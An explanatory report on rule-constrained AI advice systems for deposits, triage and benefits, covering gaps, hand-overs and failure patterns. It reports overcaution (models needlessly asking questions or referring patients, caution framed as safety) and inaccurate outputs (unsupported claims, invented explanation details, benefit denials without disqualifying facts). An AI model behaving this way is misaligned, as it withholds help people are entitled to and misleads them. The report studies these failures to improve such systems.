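Decision trees are still useful despite open texture, because clear cases come up constantly. On some questions, having a fixed rule is more important than having the ideal one. Hart mentions which side of the road to drive on, and a 30-day limit for landlords is similar.

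Sergot and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the British Nationality Act, which leaves phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" undefined. They found that these phrases came up only at the lowest level of detail, after concrete questions such as when and where someone was born. The deposit tree is similar in that only tenants who got a list on time and did not agree to the deductions reach the question about wear and tear.

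Sergot and colleagues' program assumed that a vague term applied and attached it to the conclusion as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The tenant with the picture hooks could likewise be advised to reclaim the whole deposit if the holes are fair wear and tear. She would then know what the dispute is about, though it would remain unsettled. They also considered rules of thumb based on earlier cases, but left them out of the program and warned that such rules might not cover every case.

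A human adviser may not have a definite answer either. Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* gives the example of a man who runs a rickshaw business through the park. On Hart's account, a judge who decides whether a rickshaw is a vehicle makes new law, so nobody could have looked up the answer beforehand. An adviser can usefully predict what a judge would think of 40 small holes, but the judge may decide otherwise.

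### When silence counts as "no"

The closed-world assumption turns every answer of "unknown" into a "no", so it treats questions that the facts don't settle as settled.

Suppose a woman phones a triage line about indigestion. Her left arm aches too, but she blames a heavy suitcase and doesn't mention it, so the nurse's note contains nothing about her arm. Under the closed-world assumption, the system answers "no" when it reaches a question about pain in the arm. It continues to the less urgent questions and may recommend an antacid. If it recorded the answer as "unknown" instead, someone could ask her about the arm.

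ALLMTS, the triage system by Janiszewski and colleagues, makes this assumption, which may partly explain its poor results on outside cases. It returned no recommendation in 9 of its own 566 test cases, and a nurse would notice that. The woman with the aching arm would probably get a recommendation that looked normal, because the system would answer "yes" to a milder question about indigestion.

Silence is good evidence of "no" only when the record is complete. If a tenant's full bank statement for March shows no payment from the landlord, none reached that account that month. But if her message doesn't mention a payment, she may have left it out. Under the *local* closed-world assumption, an unstated fact counts as false only if someone has declared the record complete for that kind of fact.

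*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models can follow instructions about missing facts. Each of 320 scenarios appeared in three versions with identical facts, and the prompt told the model to treat missing facts as unknown, as false, or as false only where the record was complete. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered 96% of all questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 78% of the scenarios where the instruction could change the answer. The six models ranged from 18% to 99% on this second measure.

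Several models were too cautious with complete records. When they had to choose whether to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, five of the six asked for information in 21% to 46% of the cases they should have denied. Needless questions do less harm than wrongly denying a request, but they make an interview longer. The test did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which might do better.

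The tree's author can mark each question to show whether a missing answer counts as "no". The software can then apply the marks, so a constrained system doesn't have to depend on the model for this.

A conclusion drawn from missing information should also be open to revision. Under the Nationality Act, an abandoned newborn whose parents are unknown counts as a citizen. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act has no provision for cases where someone later identifies the parents and they did not qualify. They also warned against assuming that the rules are complete. If another law offered a different route to citizenship, someone who failed to qualify under this Act might still be a citizen.

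### Ask, refuse, hand over or answer anyway

Asking again is the easiest response to a gap, but it works only if the person can find the missing fact. The tenant whose flatmate moved abroad might find an email from the landlord confirming receipt of the keys. But more questions about a deposit won't help the tenant whose landlord changed the locks.

Refusing to answer avoids wrong advice, but it leaves the person with the same problem, and they may take it to a general chatbot. For a locked-out tenant, a refusal is acceptable only if it includes the phone number of someone who can help that day.

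Handing the case to an adviser gives the person better help if the service has enough advisers, but the system first has to recognise that it should stop. Models that make the decision themselves are often bad at this. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits. More than half lacked a fact that the decision required. Even with the relevant law and official guidance, four AI products recognised on average only 15% of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

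Instructions to hold back made some models too cautious. With these instructions, GPT-5.2 recognised 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

A checklist worked better. One model call listed what the state's guide required, another looked for each item in the facts, and a third reviewed the result. With Sonnet 4.5, this method got 89% right on both complete and incomplete cases. It also named the missing facts, so an official would know what to ask. The models tested are no longer the newest. The researchers also created the gaps by removing facts from complete cases, and real gaps can be harder to recognise, for example when a claimant gives a vague answer.

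A decision tree that allows "unknown" as an answer keeps unanswered questions visible, much as the checklist does. Afane and colleagues point out that early legal expert systems deferred when they lacked a required fact.

The remaining option is to let the model answer freely and clearly label the advice as unchecked. Labeling the right sentences is difficult if one reply mixes checked and unchecked advice. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. By default, the models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told them to answer only from the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

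Even with that sentence, the models sometimes overstated what the material did cover. For example, they turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. A stronger model graded the answers and found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts. The pilot had only 30 cases, but it suggests that a general warning above the reply is not enough. A deposit system could show the tree's conclusion word for word and put the model's own answer in a separate box marked "No lawyer has checked this advice".

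### Using the rules' own "unknown"

One way to choose which cases go to a person is "Division by Competence", a pattern in the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues. The rules decide every case they can. If they return "unknown" or contradict each other, a model assesses the case and a person receives it with the model's assessment attached as a non-binding note.

In one example, the rules admit one university applicant and reject another, but produce no decision for a third, who has a degree from Bologna and an English test score of 7.0. An admissions officer receives her file with the model's assessment of whether she is likely to qualify. If the model fails to respond, the officer still receives the file, with a note recording the failure.

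The model's confidence does not affect which cases are handed over. This seems right, because models readily denied benefits without the necessary facts. A rule such as "hand over if the model is less than 80% sure" would probably have let many of those denials through.

If the same kind of case keeps coming up, a model can draft a rule for it and an expert can approve the draft. The tree then covers more cases, and fewer need a person. Nobody has yet measured how well this works.

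Handing a case over when the rules return "unknown" also has a serious limit, because they can return "unknown" only for questions they contain. The tenant who got £600 back can answer every question in the rules, so her case never triggers a hand-over.

### Letting the most cautious verdict stand

A model that reads the tenant's whole story could catch some of these cases. This would apply "Fail-Safe Union", another pattern in the catalogue, in which several sources assess the same case and the most cautious assessment is used. Adding a source can make the outcome more cautious but never less.

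Handschuh and colleagues describe a payment desk that can release, hold or block a payment. The rules check the amount and the account, while the model reads the stated purpose. The model might hold a small payment because the stated purpose includes an instruction to the clerk not to call back. If the model fails to respond or returns an unreadable answer, the system holds the payment.

The best figures for this pattern come from an invoice-payment system built for a hackathon, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on invented invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took the figures from the developers' files and did not rerun the tests.

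| | Bad invoices paid, out of 300 | Bad invoices paid in a blind test, out of 600 | Legitimate invoices held, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 337 | 2 |
| Code checks alone | 89 | 174 | Not given |
| Fail-Safe Union | 0 | 29 | 7 |

The blind test took place before the developers added some later checks, so it is probably a better guide to how such a system handles unfamiliar invoices. In that test, the model and the code checks together let through about 5% of the bad invoices. If the two had missed invoices independently, about 98 would have passed both (337 × 174 ÷ 600). Only 29 did, so the two mostly missed different invoices, which is why combining them is worthwhile.

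The drawback is more false alarms. The union held 3.5% of legitimate invoices, compared with 1% for the model alone, and each additional source can add more. Five independent sources that each wrongly hold 3% of payments would together hold about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14).

This is a good trade for payments, because wrongly holding a payment usually delays it by a day, while a fraud costs the whole amount. It would work badly in telephone triage, where the more cautious outcome is more urgent care. The unguided model in the test by Janiszewski and colleagues over-triaged 44% of callers, so combining it with ALLMTS in this way would over-triage at least 44%, however well ALLMTS followed the protocols.

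It isn't obvious whether "reclaim" or "wait" is the more cautious advice about a deposit, since a tenant who waits too long could lose her claim. Sending the case to an adviser is cautious either way. The model could therefore be limited to requesting a hand-over when a tenant mentions something the tree has no question about, such as a payment of £600. If it missed the payment, she would be no worse off than with the tree alone.

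### What coverage is worth

Suppose a deposit service receives 1,000 cases, and its tree has a correct path for 800 of them. The system gets 97% of those right, or 776. If a free-form model handles the other 200 and gets 60% right, the total rises by 120 to 896. If advisers handle them instead and get 95% right, the total is 966. These percentages are invented to show how coverage affects the result.

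| Cases the tree covers | Correct, with the model handling the rest | Correct, with advisers handling the rest | Cases for advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 785 | 960 | 500 |
| 800 | 896 | 966 | 200 |
| 900 | 933 | 968 | 100 |

Each extra percentage point of coverage adds 3.7 correct answers per 1,000 cases (10 × (0.97 − 0.60)) if the model handles the cases that don't fit the tree, but only 0.2 if advisers do. Advisers would also have ten fewer cases to handle, so a service with good advisers would extend its tree mainly to reduce their workload.

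These totals apply if the system recognises every case its tree doesn't cover. The next table keeps coverage at 800 cases, under the assumption that the tree gives a wrong answer whenever the system fails to recognise an uncovered case.

| Uncovered cases the system recognises | Correct, with the model handling them | Correct, with advisers handling them |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 896 | 966 |
| 100 | 836 | 871 |
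| None | 776 | 776 |

A service that recognises half of its gaps and hands those cases to excellent advisers gets 871 cases right. It would get 896 right if it recognised every gap and handed those cases to a mediocre model. Recognising more gaps can therefore help more than improving how the service handles the ones it already recognises.

People harmed by an unnoticed gap may not find out for a long time. Afane and colleagues describe how Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. Its designers had given it no way to detect when it had too little information. Many people lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light.

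A deposit service could look for gaps in its tree with fairly little effort. It could end each interview by asking whether anything else has happened with the deposit, and stop using a tree that nobody has checked against the current law. An adviser could also read a random sample of finished cases. If 100 of 900 answered cases did not actually fit the tree, a sample of 20 would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (8/9)²⁰ ≈ 0.91). The adviser would need to read the tenant's original message as well as the trace, because the trace covers only the questions in the tree.

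## How do constrained systems go wrong?

A case can fit its tree perfectly and still lead to wrong advice. Suppose a tenant hands back her keys on 2 May. On 12 May her landlord emails a list with one deduction, £200 for a sofa that had only faded in the sun, and she replies, "OK, got it." On 20 June, with the landlord still holding her £900 deposit, she writes to the deposit system, "My old landlord wants £200 for a sofa I never damaged."

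The right answers are yes to the first three questions and no to questions 4 and 5. The answer to question 4 is no because she never agreed to pay. She should reclaim the whole deposit. The table shows six ways she could get different advice.

| Step | What goes wrong | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tree | Her message doesn't mention a deposit, so the system opens a tree about unpaid bills | A complete trace of the wrong tree |
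| Asking | The model rewords question 4 as "Did you reply to the list in writing?" | An ordinary "yes", unless the system also stores the words she saw |
| Understanding | She sees the correct question but thinks "OK, got it" counts as agreement | An ordinary "yes" |
| Reading | She writes, "I said 'OK, got it' but never agreed to pay", and the model records "yes" | Her words beside an answer that contradicts them |
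| Applying the rule | The tree's author specified that any written reply counts as agreement | A trace that matches the tree exactly |
| Explaining | The rules return "reclaim the whole deposit", but the model tells her to pay for the sofa first | An outcome and a message that disagree, if the system stores both |

The middle four failures all produce a "yes" at question 4 and cost her £200. An adviser who saw only the recorded answers couldn't tell them apart, although each needs a different fix.

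### Starting in the wrong tree

Liu and colleagues' system picked the wrong medical flowchart for about 15% of opening statements. The researchers sorted these errors into three kinds. Among statements written by GPT-4o, half of the errors involved symptoms that belong to more than one flowchart. Another 31% occurred because the system gave too much weight to the patient's age or sex. For example, when a baby kept rubbing her ear, it chose the flowchart for crying infants instead of the one for earache.

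The remaining errors came from distracting details. A 12-year-old girl described an uncomfortable feeling in her chest and added that it was making her anxious. The system chose the anxiety flowchart instead of the one for chest pain.

The reason someone gives when booking may be no better a guide. Brodeur and colleagues had to exclude two patients during their conversations with AMIE because they wanted to discuss problems that were outside the study and different from the reason recorded for their visit. One problem was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

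A trace of the wrong tree can look sensible. A run of "unknown" or off-topic answers may mean the system chose the wrong tree, and a reviewer can check by comparing the opening message with the tree. The system can also state its choice before it starts: "I'll check whether you can get your deposit back. Is that what you need?" This would work well for the tenant, but the girl with chest discomfort might accept the anxiety flowchart. Her safety depends more on whether that flowchart contains a question that redirects her, as some questions in ALLMTS do.

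### Between the question and the recorded answer

Models seem fairly good at keeping to a script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025) reviews three studies of AI voice interviewers, and none reported that an interviewer invented questions or asked them out of order. One interviewer handled a 123-question survey that took about half an hour.

Even when a model asks a question at the right point, rewording it can change its meaning. The simplest protection is to show the approved wording and let the model add an explanation underneath. Software by Handschuh and colleagues includes a tool that presents a question exactly as written, without using a model. If the model rewords questions, the trace should include the words it used. The trace of the iron-burn interview had a column for the tenant's words but none for the model's.

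If the tenant misunderstands the approved question, the trace still contains a valid answer and nothing looks wrong. A better question would ask for something she can report without making a legal judgement, such as "What did you write back?" The model would then have to judge whether a reply like "OK, got it" is agreement. It could get this wrong, but a reviewer could see the mistake.

*CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and medical claims against written sources. In one case, the system misread a genuine rule that it quoted. It marked the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour as supported, although the quoted rule sets the limit at 15. Code that compared the two numbers would have caught this. In live sessions, speech recognition caused more trouble than the checking did, producing phrases such as "drink white driving". Because the transcript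 may contain such errors, a telephone service should keep the recording.

Stored facts can cause similar mistakes. Jagga and colleagues warn that TRACE, their maternal triage system, can misclassify an emergency if the patient's profile has an outdated value and her message doesn't correct it.

### Trouble with "no" and with time

Deng and colleagues tested their system, CPGPrompt, with GPT-4o on the 323 patients generated from its trees. The abstract gives F1 scores of 0.85 to 1.00 for deciding whether to refer a patient. The scores for finding the exact pathway were lower, at 0.47 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. The results table differs slightly for headache, with 0.90 for referral and 0.44 for the pathway.

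The referral scores are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the patients needed a referral. A program that referred everyone would have scored 0.87 on headache, 0.97 on prostate cancer and 1.00 on back pain. CPGPrompt missed no headache patient who needed a referral, but its published precision implies that it referred 21 or 22 of the 30 who didn't need one.

Many headache notes contain denials, such as "denies neurological deficits", and the system often referred these patients anyway. For the 30 patients who needed no referral, its pathway score was 0.06. Denials caused less trouble with prostate cancer, where most decisions depend on whether a test result is above a threshold.

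The difficulty with back pain was that the model sometimes failed to combine phrases about time correctly. For example, the guideline separates a first episode within the past 12 weeks from pain that has not improved after one to six weeks.

CPGPrompt also tended to stop earlier in the tree than the correct path did. Deng and colleagues regard this caution as a safety benefit, although it leads to unnecessary referrals for some patients.

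The log makes these mistakes fairly easy to find, because a reviewer can check each "yes" against the note. Software could send any "yes" about a sentence containing "no", "denies" or "without" to a second reader. It could also compare durations itself if the model reported only the dates.

### How small errors add up

Liu and colleagues' system misread 1.89% of brief answers and went to the wrong step as a result. If a flowchart takes five answers, the chance of avoiding this error throughout is 0.9811⁵ ≈ 0.91. The system also has to choose the right flowchart, which it did 84.66% of the time, so the chance of getting both right is 0.8466 × 0.91 ≈ 0.77.

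| Brief answers needed | No misreading | Right flowchart and no misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 83% |
| 5 | 91% | 77% |
| 10 | 83% | 70% |
| 20 | 68% | 58% |

The earlier estimate of 81% for five answers used the average error rate for all kinds of answers, which is lower than the rate for brief ones. In a short interview, choosing the flowchart causes more error than misreading answers, but misreadings cause more after about nine brief answers.

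The calculation assumes that every answer has the same chance of being misread, whatever happened earlier and whoever is answering. The test results suggest otherwise, because the system misread more of the brief answers written by one model, Gemini, which often expressed "yes" indirectly. Real people also differ in how directly they answer.

Suppose all the misreadings happened to a quarter of patients, whose answers the system misread 7.56% of the time. The overall chance of five correct readings would rise only from 91% to 92%, but those patients would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one misreading (1 − 0.9244⁵ ≈ 0.33). A system can therefore be accurate on average and still work badly for people who speak in a particular way.

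The real figure could also be higher because a wrong turn sometimes leads to the right advice by luck, for instance if both branches end in "see your doctor". If asking people to confirm their answers caught half of the misreadings, the five-answer figure would rise from 91% to 95%. But the real figure could be lower because language models wrote all the answers in this test, and the calculation leaves out misunderstood questions, wrong rules and faulty explanations.

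### Was the fact missing, or the rule misapplied?

When an interview ends in wrong advice, the developer needs to know whether the system failed to obtain a fact or had the fact and drew the wrong conclusion. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these errors apart in telephone calls about eye problems. The method compares the model's advice with two conclusions from a rule engine, one based on the transcript and the other on the patient's full story.

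| Rules applied to the full story | Rules applied to the transcript | Model's advice | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The interview missed a deciding fact |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model had the facts but misapplied the rule |
| Wrong | Either | Either | The rules are wrong, or the software misread the story |

One simulated caller was seeing floaters after a gas bubble in the eye had gone. Before training on conversations labelled with 70 rules, the model asked about flashes and vision loss but not about recent surgery, and it classed the case as urgent rather than as an emergency. After training, it asked about surgery in the past six weeks. The caller mentioned a procedure for a detached retina, and because of that answer the model correctly advised emergency care.

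Across 201 cases, training raised the share of emergencies the model recognised from 9.5% to 69.0%. By contrast, GPT-5.5's agreement with the reference answers was 68% with the table of rules in its prompt and 75% without it. The trained model gives its own advice, so neither design is a constrained system.

The three-way comparison worked less well as a diagnosis because the rule engine covered only part of the table and often misread the text. The engine's conclusions differed from the reference answers in 72 cases. In 33 of these, it had extracted the facts incorrectly, and the model's own advice was right in 29 of those. On urgent cases, the engine did slightly better with the transcript than with the full story, because extra details in the story could trigger emergency rules by mistake.

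A constrained system should suit this method better because it already has a complete rule engine. The developer could have a person answer the tree's questions twice, once from the full story and once from the transcript, and run both sets of answers through the rules. Comparing the person's transcript answers with the ones the model recorded would also reveal anything the model misread.

### Wrong rules and wrong explanations

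Finding a rule that is wrong for everyone requires comparing many cases. Nurses have marked 17.8% of TRACE's emergency flags as unnecessary, and clinicians can look for rules that keep appearing among them. In the test data, almost half of its flags for women who had recently given birth were false alarms, compared with about a third for pregnant women. The groups were small, but this suggests where to look first. For the deposit tree, a lawyer could review every case that ended with a "yes" at question 4 and would soon notice that people were losing money over a mere "OK, got it".

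An explanation can be wrong even if the decision is right. Wang and colleagues found that, in an earlier set of their training conversations, roughly 19% of the stated reasons included findings the caller had never mentioned. Handschuh and colleagues recommend linking every sentence of an explanation to a step in the rules' reasoning, or using fixed templates. They also suggest having the model return the decision in a separate field, which software can compare exactly with the rules' decision. That comparison would not catch a message that gives the right decision and then tells the tenant to pay for the sofa first, so a fixed template is safer for telling her what to do next.

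### Five failure patterns

Handschuh and colleagues also name five design faults that tend to pass review because they resemble good practice. They identified most of these faults while judging entries at a hackathon. The deposit examples are invented.

| Failure pattern | Example in a deposit system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Silent Rule Override | Code changes the judge's "unclear" to "yes" before the rules receive it | Write the correction as a rule, so that it appears in the trace |
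| Circular Evaluation | The developer chooses the pass mark after seeing the results | Fix the cases, correct answers and criteria before the first run |
| Self-Judge | The model that wrote a letter to the landlord also approves it | Let rules check what they can, and use a different model or prompt for the rest |
| Prose Policy | The 30-day limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt | Turn it into a rule that software applies |
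| Decorative Check | The system records that a quotation is false but accepts the answer anyway | Make acceptance depend on the check |

Wang and colleagues found that code in their own tests was silently overriding the model's advice. The code could read the patient's hidden details, and when its result differed from the model's advice, it replaced the advice in both the conversation and the records. This happened in 19 to 44 cases per run. The override also hid that one version of the model ended 80 of 201 conversations without giving any advice. The researchers switched the code off for their main results.

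They acknowledge that their evaluation was also partly circular, because the 201 test cases had influenced the rules and the choice of model. GPT-5.4 both wrote and approved Shen and colleagues' medical trees, which makes them an example of Self-Judge.

A silent override is probably the most serious of the five failures for anyone who relies on an execution trace, because it makes the record of a particular case false. The other four weaken the evidence that a system works.

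### What people do during an interview

Nearly half of the visitors to Infermedica's chatbot left before finishing, so it couldn't advise them. *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms* (2025) quotes a participant who complained that a chatbot had asked the same questions as a questionnaire but taken ten times as long, though only 6 of the 75 chatbot users made negative comments. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), dropouts were concentrated among people who had to answer by voice, so letting people choose between buttons, typing and speech should reduce dropouts.

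People finish conversations more often when they have a strong reason to. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, 100 of the 114 patients who started a conversation before a clinic appointment completed it. Technical problems, departures from the study's procedure and two exclusions account for the other 14.

When an interview looks abandoned, the system may have ended it by mistake. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports that, in a study with only 30 participants, a chatbot ended seven interviews because it mistook something the person said for a request to stop. Asking "Do you want to stop now?" would have prevented most of these endings.

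Some people shape their answers to get the result they want. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* describes patients in South Africa who complained of chest pain or collapse because they had learned it would get them seen sooner. Doctors often noticed during the consultation but found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. Those patients were dealing with human staff, whereas a published decision tree would make it easier to find out which answers work. The tenant has less to gain by lying, because her landlord can produce the email. The risk is greater when the answers give access to something scarce, such as an earlier appointment or a benefit.

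People also follow some kinds of advice more than others. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* examined calls to NHS 111, England's non-emergency health line. Of callers advised to look after themselves, 83% used no further service, while only 42% of those told to go to an emergency department did so. The comparison is imperfect because doing nothing counts as following self-care advice, and the records gave the advice for only about a third of the calls. Still, the results suggest that under-triage is especially dangerous, because people tend to accept reassurance.

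Symptom checkers show a similar tendency. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* cites a study of 158,000 consultations in which 32% of users planned less urgent care after seeing the result, and 4% planned more urgent care. The study did not assess whether the advice was right.

Users who reject advice may have noticed a real error. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports that one of the main reasons people gave for not following advice was that they could not describe their complaint accurately. A system could show users the answers it recorded and let them correct mistakes before giving a conclusion.

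An official name can make people trust a system too much. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that in the British government's test of GOV.UK Chat, which writes free-form advice from official guidance, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) adds that users expect warnings about accuracy. They may still not check the answers. People would probably place similar trust in a decision tree on a court's website, and its orderly questions might increase that trust.

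People may also stop reading too soon. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which helps people in Britain with tax, describes its test of the GOV.UK chatbot in *New GOV.UK chatbot*. One answer opened with a line that users could easily take as definitive, and only then told them to check whether their income was over a threshold. The deposit system could put "if you did not agree to the £200 in writing" in the first line of its advice, where a tenant is most likely to see it.
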